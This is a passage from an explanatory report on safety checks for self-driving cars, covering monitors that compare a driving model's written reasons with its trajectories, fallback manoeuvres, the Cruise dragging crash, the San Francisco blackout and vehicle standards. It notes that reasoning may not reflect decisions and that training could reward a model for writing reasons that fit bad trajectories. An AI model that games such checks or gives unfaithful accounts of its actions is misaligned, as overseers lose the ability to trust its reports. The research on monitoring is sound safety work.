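Most sentences are harder to check because they describe a movement in relation to something else. In one case that Yu and colleagues studied, Alpamayo wrote that it would move slightly left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into the lane. The car did move left within the lane, from about one metre right of the centre to half a metre left of it. But the road curved to the right, so the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading and appeared to contradict the sentence.

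Yu and colleagues built three monitors and tested them on the 100 cases with reliable written reasons. In 26 of these, the trajectory did not match the action described in the written reason. The simplest monitor used a list of 200 phrases to turn the written reason into labels such as "stop", and compared them with labels for the trajectory. The other two used an AI model, called the judge, to score the match from 1 to 5, and raised an alarm at 1 or 2. One gave the judge only the car's planned positions, speeds and accelerations. The other added the car's position in its lane, taken from a detailed map.

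| Information compared with the sentence | Judge | Contradictions caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Planned movement | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Movement and lane | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Movement and lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Movement and lane | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
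| Movement and lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Giving the judge information about the lane helped more than using a more capable judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, caught more contradictions when given lane information than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it, with about the same number of false alarms. Some of the remaining errors came from reading the sentence too literally. For example, Qwen rejected a "stop" because the almost stationary car was creeping forward at a few centimetres a second. The judges also had no information about other vehicles, so they could only guess whether the car was keeping its distance from the one ahead.

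Speed is a serious problem because Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek's model could check about one plan in 38 and Qwen one in 305, because they generate hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Jev almost keeps up because it outputs only a probability for each score, but it had the most false alarms of the judges that received lane information. Since each plan overlaps with the next, a car may not need to check every one, but Yu and colleagues do not establish how often it should.

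Even the best result, 4 false alarms in 74 consistent cases, is about 5%. At ten plans a second, that would mean a false alarm roughly every two seconds if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, and the researchers chose their cases for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving could be quite different. When the researchers required two alarms in a row, with Qwen as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of contradictions caught fell from 88% to 60%.

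A contradiction is some evidence that a trajectory is unsafe. Seven of the nine unsafe trajectories were among the 26 that did not match their sentences. The best monitor flagged those seven, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. A simple check for other road users within two seconds' travel flagged four of the unsafe trajectories and 33 of the safe ones. This check is a weak baseline, and the simulator did not supply the data that more advanced safety monitors need. On these figures, an alarm would justify asking the model for a new plan but would be a poor reason to brake hard.

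### When the written reason is wrong

People removed the 50 unreliable sentences before testing the monitors. No car can yet do this, and the detection rates above depend on it. Of the 50 sentences, 43 contained a claim about the scene that was false or unsupported by the images. In one, Alpamayo's stated plan was to keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, the plan was to overtake by moving left, towards an oncoming car.

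The sentences were much better for routine driving. The researchers accepted 61 of 75 about keeping to a lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about giving way. The check is therefore least reliable for the manoeuvres that need it most. If the sentence is wrong, a trajectory that contradicts it may be the safer choice. If Alpamayo had generated a sentence about overtaking but a trajectory that stayed in its lane, a monitor would have raised an alarm even though the trajectory was the better output.

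One researcher did most of this labelling alone. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, two people at first agreed about the reliability of only 13 of 19 sentences, so even people find reliability hard to judge. NVIDIA has released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may behave differently.

A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with how it chose its path. VLADriveBench, a study cited by Yu and colleagues, altered the written reasoning of driving models to see whether their driving changed. Changing the text affected Alpamayo 1.5's driving but not ORION's. Comparing the text with the path still reveals a mismatch in a model like ORION, but a match is little evidence of why the model chose that path.

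Training can also weaken the check. NVIDIA rewarded an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, for making its reasoning and actions agree. This should reduce real contradictions, but a model could also earn the reward by writing a sentence that fits a bad trajectory. In another study that Yu and colleagues cite, a person evaluated Alpamayo models and found that further training often improved the trajectories while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

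### Safe now, impossible later

A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still make the trip impossible. For example, an electric taxi might have 12 kilometres of range left and be 9 kilometres from its depot. If it takes a 5-kilometre detour and is still 9 kilometres from the depot afterwards, it will run out of charge 2 kilometres short, even though the detour involves no risk of collision.

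In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor for this kind of contradiction. A mission consists of checkpoints the car has to reach, a destination, areas it must not enter and a limited amount of fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if the car stays safe at every step and can still complete the mission. Otherwise, a simple controller takes over, keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

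They tested it in a simulator by corrupting the planner's commands, for example so that the car skipped a checkpoint. They tested each monitor on the same 108 runs.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks whether the car is breaking a mission rule now | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving dangers only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
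| Simplex, which switches to a trusted controller | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving dangers and the mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The zeros for the two driving monitors are weak evidence, since neither had any information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checks only the present is a fairer comparison. It detected many of the faults and intervened far more often, but the car completed no more missions than one with no monitor, because it is often too late to recover once a rule is broken. Looking ahead only one or two steps had a similar problem, with about 52% to 54% of missions completed. Looking ahead four steps raised completion to 72%, and looking further hardly helped.

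Tsai and Hariri also ran missions without faults, in which the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. These rates vary irregularly, and the completion rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six runs for each setting. In the main test, the monitor intervened in all 30 failed runs, 24 of which involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. Detecting a contradiction was not enough if the fallback controller could not handle dense traffic.

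### Two commands for one wheel

A contradiction between controllers is easy to detect because they send numerical commands to the same part of the car, but deciding what to do about it is harder. Suppose the planner steers 3 degrees left to avoid a cyclist while the lane-keeping software steers 3 degrees right to stay in the lane. Averaging the two commands would send the car straight into the cyclist, so the system has to follow one and ignore the other.

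Conflicting braking commands are easier to resolve. If one controller commands a deceleration of 2 m/s² and another commands 6 m/s², the car can use the higher value, which satisfies both. That rule is dangerous if the second controller is reacting to a false alarm on a motorway, but it does give a definite result. The brake module in Uber's Tempe car had no way to rank competing commands.

Commands to different parts can also conflict, because braking and steering share the grip of the same tyres. Braking at 7 m/s² while turning with a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² requires √(7² + 7²), or 9.9 m/s² in total. That is about the limit on a dry road and impossible on a wet one, but a check that tests each command separately would accept both, because each is possible alone.

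Engineers usually need to set a priority rule in advance for resolving such contradictions. Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, puts passenger safety first, then passengers' feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. When parts of the car give conflicting reports, her program checks which report bears on the highest priority. She tried it on a simulation of the Tempe crash, in which the camera software kept changing its label and the lidar detected a large moving object. The program relied on the lidar and recommended that the car slow down and veer. Because she had written the changing labels into the simulation, the test shows that the logic works on this case but not how it would perform on real sensor data.

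The wording of a priority matters as much as its rank. Gilpin's program classifies an object as a threat only if it is large, close and moving, so a lorry parked across the lane does not qualify. It also classifies passengers as safe only while the car keeps roughly the same speed and direction, so an emergency stop would break the rule meant to protect them. A list of priorities for public roads would also have to put people outside the car at the top, alongside passengers, because a hard stop that throws a passenger against the seat belt may save a pedestrian's life.

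A fixed ranking also needs a rule for handing over control. If the emergency controller takes control whenever the danger passes a threshold and gives it back as soon as the danger drops back below it, control may switch back and forth several times a second. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for giving control back than for taking it.

### When everything agrees and the car is wrong

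On an unlit road, a pedestrian in dark clothing steps out 40 metres ahead of a car whose VLA uses only cameras. The pedestrian is barely visible in the images, and the model doesn't detect them. Its written plan is to keep its speed because the road is clear, and its trajectory matches that plan. The plan is also consistent with the previous ten, an empty road at night is ordinary, the trip can still be completed, and no other controller reports a conflict. The car hits the pedestrian even though every check passed.

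Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when the same problem can affect them all. Alpamayo's words and trajectory come from one network and the same images, so an error in what the network detects will often appear in both. Comparing ten successive camera frames hardly helps, because darkness affects them all. Common knowledge about streets does not depend on the camera, but it cannot reveal who is on a particular street. Two controllers may rely on the same list of objects and so share its errors. Even separate sensors can agree on something false, as in the attacks that alter camera and lidar data together.

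The system is most likely to notice that the model has missed the pedestrian on the unlit road if it compares the model's output with data from a sensor that does not depend on visible light. A lidar emits its own light, and at 40 metres it would probably return a cluster of points where the model has reported an empty lane.

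## What should the vehicle do when a check fails?

When lidar detects a cluster of points in a lane that the driving model has reported as empty, there is good reason to doubt the car's plan, but the mismatch doesn't show what the car should do instead. The car keeps moving while its software chooses, and each option can hurt someone.

### Why no response is always safe

Hard braking protects a person ahead but endangers people in the vehicles behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, 25 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then also brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits the front one at a relative speed of about 43 km/h. If the front car had braked at 3 m/s² and the driver behind had responded the same way, with the same delay and braking at 8 m/s², the gap would never have fallen below about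 20 metres.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers tried different braking rates and reaction times and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe.

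A car that stops gently may still stop in a bad place. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the options on different types of road. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in great danger because the traffic around it is moving much faster. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, but it may not stay safe as traffic changes. In a town, speeds are lower and drivers are used to stopped vehicles, so stopping in the lane is less likely to cause a serious crash.

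A vehicle that stops when a check fails can still do harm by blocking the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of such stops. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew.

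Pulling over means crossing space that a cyclist may be using, and the car has to do this with sensors that may have just failed a check. Driving on is also dangerous, because the car would rely on the same sensors.

The term "minimal risk condition" can mislead, because the stop only has to reduce the risk, which may still be high. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if a car could only stop in unacceptably dangerous places on a road, developers should perhaps exclude that road from its operational design domain (ODD), even if the car can drive there normally. Their reasoning is sound, but applying it strictly would exclude many bridges and tunnels without a shoulder, so developers and regulators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable when a car stops.

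### A ladder of responses

The possible responses form a rough ladder, and each needs different parts of the car to keep working.

| Response | When it is suitable | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the plan | The error is small and there is time to use another trajectory | Normal steering, braking and sensing, and a second trajectory that has passed the check |
| Slow down | The car is unsure about something ahead and traffic behind has time to react | Brakes, and sensors that cover the road ahead and behind |
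| Leave the traffic lane | The car cannot finish the trip but can still drive a short distance | Steering, brakes, sensors to the side and rear, and enough backup power to reach a stopping place |
| Stop at once | A collision is close, or the car can no longer steer or sense well enough to go further | Brakes with their own backup power, and steering that can at least hold its course |
| Ask a human | The car is somewhere it can safely wait for an answer | A radio link, cameras and power for both |

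The car doesn't have to try these in order. If a person is 15 metres away, it should stop at once. It can also combine them, for example by slowing down, leaving the lane and then asking for help.

Pulling onto the shoulder requires much more from the backup systems than an emergency stop in the lane. At 90 km/h, a hard stop at 6 m/s² takes about four seconds. A gentle stop on the shoulder at 2 m/s² takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres, and the car may first have to drive half a kilometre to find a gap in the barrier. A car whose backup battery can power the brakes for ten seconds can stop in its lane but may not reach the shoulder.

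The backup also has to survive whatever disabled the main system. Two steering motors connected to one battery both stop when the battery fails. Kröger and Brettin recommend backups of different designs, and point to the nuclear industry, which learned that adding more identical parts does not make a vital safety system reliable enough. Nuclear plants can use diesel generators of different designs for emergency power. Similarly, a car could use radar to guide the pullover if the camera is in doubt.

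Once the car is using its backup, it has to act before the backup fails too. A car that loses its main power supply may still drive normally, but one more failure could leave it unable to stop under control.

### When to hand control back

A checker that has intervened also needs separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back, or the car may alternate between two plans.

Suppose the checker measures the car's spare distance, which is the actual gap to the vehicle ahead minus the required gap. The planner follows too closely and uses up 2 metres of spare distance a second, while the fallback controller restores it at the same rate. The checker runs ten times a second. For simplicity, assume the car changes speed instantly.

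With a single threshold at zero, the planner reduces the spare distance from 0.1 metres to −0.1 metres, and the fallback takes over. At the next check the spare distance is 0.1 metres again, so the planner gets control back. Control switches between them ten times a second. A real car can't change speed that quickly, so it would follow neither plan properly.

Suppose the checker intervenes at 0 metres but releases control only at 6 metres. The fallback takes three seconds to restore that distance and the planner takes another three to use it up, so control switches once every three seconds instead of ten times a second. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis.

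The intervention and release thresholds have to be further apart than the normal fluctuation in the measurements. If the measured distance can be a metre too high or too low, thresholds less than 2 metres apart could let measurement errors alone switch control back and forth. Engineers should usually widen the gap by raising the release threshold, because lowering the intervention threshold could leave the fallback with too little room to prevent a collision.

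If the release threshold is too high, the car may stay under the fallback's control in dense traffic, because other drivers keep moving into the gap before it returns to 6 metres. Even a three-second cycle means that the planner has not corrected its error. The checker could count its interventions and make the car leave the lane after the third in a minute.

After some stops, the condition for moving again needs to be something other than a distance. A car that has stopped for a school bus should wait until the bus's signals are off, and a car that has hit someone should wait until that person's location is certain.

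### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. It could have avoided her by braking immediately, but it began to brake only just before impact.

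| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software classified the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car |
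| 5.8 | The software registered the wheel slip and began to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to its final stop |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. If it had not reacted to the wheel slip, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

Cruise had designed the pullover as a safety measure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose what to do after a collision based on the type of road user involved, the place of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases it pulled over to clear the road, and in others it stayed still. It misclassified this collision, so it pulled over when it should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would have been about three to 27 such collisions over the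 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven.

The car had enough information to stay where it was. It had tracked a pedestrian nearby moments earlier, it had just hit something it identified as a possible person, and a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. A check that compared the command to move with these facts could have rejected it. The wheel-slip check did detect that the car was not responding normally to its commands, but only after the car had dragged her for about four seconds.

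Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff would be justified. He suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. Earlier that year, about ten driverless cars had stopped together and blocked narrow streets in the city's North Beach district. Checking under the car is worth blocking traffic for a few minutes, even though clearing the road is a good aim after a minor scrape.

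The car waited only a twentieth of a second before setting off, so remote staff could not have prevented it. One remote worker recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise's software update makes the car stay still in the same situation.

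Waymo took these steps in a better order after the collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The NTSB reports that a remote agent first called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer.

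A moderate overload can quickly make such waits very long. Suppose 20 agents can each answer two questions a minute, so the team can handle 40. If 50 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. (These figures are illustrative, because Waymo has not published its own.)

Waymo (2026) told the utilities regulator that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended its taxi service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these were at dark signals, and some may have been due to ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest.

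The number of retrievals was almost certainly 63. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says there were at least 63, and Waymo's figure of "over 96%" implies there were at most 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

The most serious delays affected emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, probably mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

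The surge in requests does not explain every blockage. At 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge began, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while SFMTA found at least four. The agency thinks its records are also incomplete, because its staff had more urgent work than reporting these incidents.

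Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. SFCTA reports that Waymo would not disclose how many remote staff it has per car.

Reducing the number of requests for human help is a better remedy than hiring more people to answer them, because every car in an area may send a request at once. However, more cars will then cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without a person checking the decision. This remedy also addresses only one kind of emergency. An earthquake could also block roads and disrupt the phone network, so that cars face new problems and cannot request help. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies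 to write emergency plans and test them with local agencies.

### Advising a car and driving it

Waymo's agents were providing remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person controls the steering, brakes and accelerator from a distance, often with a wheel and pedals. The same problems affect remote assistance and remote driving differently.

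| Problem | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | An answer can be out of date when it arrives, for example if a light has changed | At 50 km/h, a delay of half a second means the car travels 7 metres before it responds |
| Workload | One person can help many cars, so questions can queue | One person must give a moving car full attention |
| Poor view | The person may give a wrong answer | The person may misjudge a gap or fail to notice someone |
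| Lost connection | The car can keep driving or wait, if it is able to do so safely | The car loses its driver |

Remote assistance is therefore much less sensitive to delay, as long as the car can wait safely. But Kröger and Brettin warn that remote staff may suddenly have to go from having little to do to making difficult decisions, perhaps for several cars at once, which makes mistakes more likely. Remote staff also depend mainly on the stranded car's sensors, so if a dirty camera made the car stop, the person helping may be looking at the same dirty image.

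Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

Losing the connection is especially dangerous when a remote operator is helping because the car can't drive itself safely. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls an operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can't stop the car safely, and the car's automation wasn't designed to drive there.

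One proposal is to allow remote operation only where the car can bring itself to a suitable stop, using a separate system built for that purpose. Safety would then not depend on a perfect mobile network, which nobody can guarantee. The separate system would have to detect workers and barriers well enough to stop among them, which is hard, but easier than driving through the whole site.

### Who checks the human's answer?

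On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not include what the agent could see.

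The car's first response was right, but a person's wrong answer overrode it. A remote answer can be wrong, like any other input, so the car should check it as it would check a sensor reading. An answer that keeps the car stationary usually needs little checking, but the car should act on an answer that lets it pass a school bus only if other evidence agrees.

The car sends questions to an agent when its own evidence is unclear, which makes them hard to answer correctly. It could also send them to a second agent. If each agent gave a wrong answer once in 500 questions and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 250,000. But two people who look at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake, and a second opinion on every question would have doubled the number of answers needed during the blackout. It would make more sense to require a second opinion only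 for the few questions where a wrong answer could easily injure someone, such as those about school buses or collisions.

The car can also keep checking after it has the answer. If its cameras still detect flashing lights or an extended stop arm as it starts to move, it should stop and ask again. German rules allow for a similar check. Kröger and Brettin explain that when a stationary car asks a remote operator for another manoeuvre, the operator's suggestion takes effect only if the car's own system accepts it, although the operator may switch that system off if necessary.

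### Needless stops and missed hazards

A cautious car will sometimes respond to hazards that don't exist. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the harm if the car ignores a real one and F the harm of a needless response. Responding does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

Suppose failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless hard stop on an empty street. The car should then brake hard even if the chance that the pedestrian is real is only about 0.1%. With a lorry close behind on a motorway, a needless hard stop might be a tenth as harmful as hitting the pedestrian, so the car should brake hard only if that chance is above about 9%. Slowing gently does little harm in either case, so the car can start slowing on much weaker evidence. The calculation assumes that braking prevents the harm, but gentle braking sometimes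 won't.

A single threshold for every road would therefore be a poor choice. The checker should account for traffic behind the vehicle when it sets the braking force, unless a serious collision ahead is almost certain.

Few measurements exist of how often self-driving cars brake needlessly. Among the checks described earlier, Pek's safe-distance checker raised false alarms in about one case in 114, and the best monitor of a model's written reasons did so in about one in 20, but neither rate shows how often a car in service would brake for nothing. The best available sign from real traffic is the IIHS comparison, in which other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars no more often than they rear-ended human drivers' cars, and perhaps less often. Needless braking therefore doesn't seem to be causing a large number of rear-end crashes in that fleet.

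The delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows that rear-end crashes are not the only harm. A company could measure the false alarms more directly by recording every intervention and having people judge afterwards whether the hazard was real. Missed hazards are harder to count, because a check that raises no alarm leaves nothing in that record. Engineers can find some of them by replaying recordings of ordinary drives through slower, more accurate perception software and looking for people or vehicles that the car's software missed.

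## What do standards and laws require?

A company may have to search its recordings for missed hazards, depending on which standards it follows and where its cars drive. Engineering standards are mostly voluntary, but a regulator, customer or court may expect a company to have followed them. Laws determine whether a car may go on the road and who is responsible for how it drives.

### How the standards divide the work

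ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions such as a frozen camera. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. A higher controllability rating means the harm is harder for the people involved to prevent. The ratings determine a safety level from A to D, where D is the most demanding. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same result, with 7 points for level A and 10 for level D.

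Removing the driver can raise the level. For example, a fault that makes a car accelerate by itself in traffic might have a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. If almost any driver could stop the car with the brake pedal, controllability is 1, and the total of 8 gives level B. In a driverless car nobody can press the pedal, so controllability becomes 3 and the same fault needs level D.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to choose training data and analyse a neural network's errors. UL 4600, an American standard that Philip Koopman helped to write, describes what a safety case for a whole driverless vehicle should cover, but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark.

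| Standard | Main subject | Monitoring while the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Requires ways to detect faults and reach a safe state, such as plausibility checks |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate performance or specification | One possible way to reduce a risk; the standard also requires manufacturers to monitor cars in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Covers monitoring the component and reassessing it during use |
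| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The safety case has to cover it, along with measurements that could show a claim to be wrong |

ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring a reasonableness check, but its fault detection targets malfunctions, and a working classifier that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it has not malfunctioned. The other three standards cover that error but leave engineers more freedom in how to handle it. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity, and its method for rating threats was described earlier.

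A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on the design, testing and later monitoring of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It exempts any system already in use or under development when it came out in 2025, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*.

### A safety case for one claim

A full safety case may contain thousands of claims, each with an argument and evidence. This simplified example concerns the school buses that Waymo's cars drove past.

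| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus's signals are off |
| Argument | The car detects the signals reliably, and its planner gives them priority over every reason to move |
| Evidence | In 300 tests on a closed track, with different buses and weather, the car never moved too soon |
| Doubt | A later software release could give the planner a new reason to move |

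Safety engineers call a doubt that would make the argument fail a defeater. This one came true in August 2025, when new prediction software caused Waymo's cars to clear the way for buses they should have waited for. The 300 tests would still be accurate evidence about the old release, but the claim would no longer follow from them.

Even for the old release, 300 stops without a failure do not rule out a failure rate as high as 1%, by the 3/N rule. At that rate, a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a day would pass about two of them daily.

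The company could repeat the tests for every release or add a separate check that blocks any command to move while the signals are on. The check would make the argument depend less on the planner, but the company would then need evidence that the check detects the signals and that a remote worker's wrong answer cannot override it.

### When the UN rules take effect

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, voted for two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS), Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties.

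Under the 1958 treaty, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, one member's authority approves a vehicle type before sale and the other members recognise the approval. Regulation 185 is part of this system and binds the countries that apply it. The 1998 treaty also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the 1998 treaty's technical regulations as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member is expected to begin adopting a new regulation into its own law, and must give written notice if it decides it cannot.

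Regulation 185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notification on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period. A country can also notify the UN that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force. Some news reports correctly gave January 2027, but others said the rules would take effect in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185.

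Official guidance on how to interpret the rules will probably arrive later still. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance. Authorities may have to apply the regulation with only a draft of the guidance for at least a few weeks.

### Duties on the road

The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above and divide driving into normal, critical and failure situations.

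In normal driving, the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for safety, obey traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. It must also avoid causing collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objects that this last duty is absolute, even though sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. But the duty covers only collisions the system causes, not every collision it is in. Deciding who caused a collision is the harder problem, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety fails to assign some accidents to anyone.

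The Alliance also points out that American traffic laws vary between states and towns and often call for judgement. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. This is a fair objection to testing whether a car follows every traffic rule to the letter, but it would not excuse a car that drives past a stopped school bus.

In critical situations, such as when a collision is about to happen, the system must try to reduce the harm. After a collision, the car must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. If Cruise's car had followed this rule in October 2023, it would not have dragged the woman underneath it. The Alliance complains that emergency crews may take a long time to arrive. A long wait in a motorway lane after a minor scrape could be dangerous, so the guidance needs to make clear who may let the car move and how.

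If something fails, the system may have to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. The rules establish when it must do this, but they do not prescribe how or where, according to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. Stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space could be acceptable, depending on the situation and what the car can still do.

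The manufacturer must also describe how the system responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists possible responses, including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and switching off automated functions. A manufacturer could therefore use backups of different designs, as Kröger and Brettin recommend, but the wording does not require this.

At Level 3, the car must also assess whether the person is awake and correctly seated before it begins to hand over control. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety body, proposed a further rule. The system would have to cancel the handover and bring the car to a safe stop if the person still isn't properly engaged when the time for the handover runs out.

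### How careful is a careful driver?

The general standard requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, but no crash rate exists for careful drivers alone.

One approach is to define a model driver and simulate how it would respond in each dangerous situation. UN Regulation 157, an earlier regulation for automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who begins braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. The length of this delay can determine whether an ADS passes. Suppose a person steps out 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the model driver brakes at 7.6 m/s². With a delay of 0.75 seconds, the model driver stops after about 16 metres, so an ADS that hits the person fails the comparison. But if the delay is 1.5 seconds, the model driver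 also hits the person, at about 23 km/h, and the ADS might pass.

A manufacturer could instead compare its cars' crash data with data for human drivers. The choice of which drivers to include would then matter, as it did for Waymo's results in San Francisco. Neither benchmark used there consisted only of careful drivers.

The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* favours no single approach, and manufacturers may combine several. They must explain how they interpret the standard and allow for national differences. Two authorities could therefore accept cars that met quite different standards, and the countries that recognise those approvals would have to accept both.

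Carmakers and consumer groups agree that the phrase alone is not enough. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants objective criteria that would let a regulator test whether a car meets the standard. The Alliance wants to use "absence of unreasonable risk" as the standard until research provides such criteria, and cites NHTSA's statement that the necessary data and methods "do not yet exist". An advantage of this proposal is that American regulators already use the term when they decide whether a car has a defect. But "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful", and without the comparison with a careful driver, a manufacturer would have even more freedom to choose its own threshold.

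### What the manufacturer has to show

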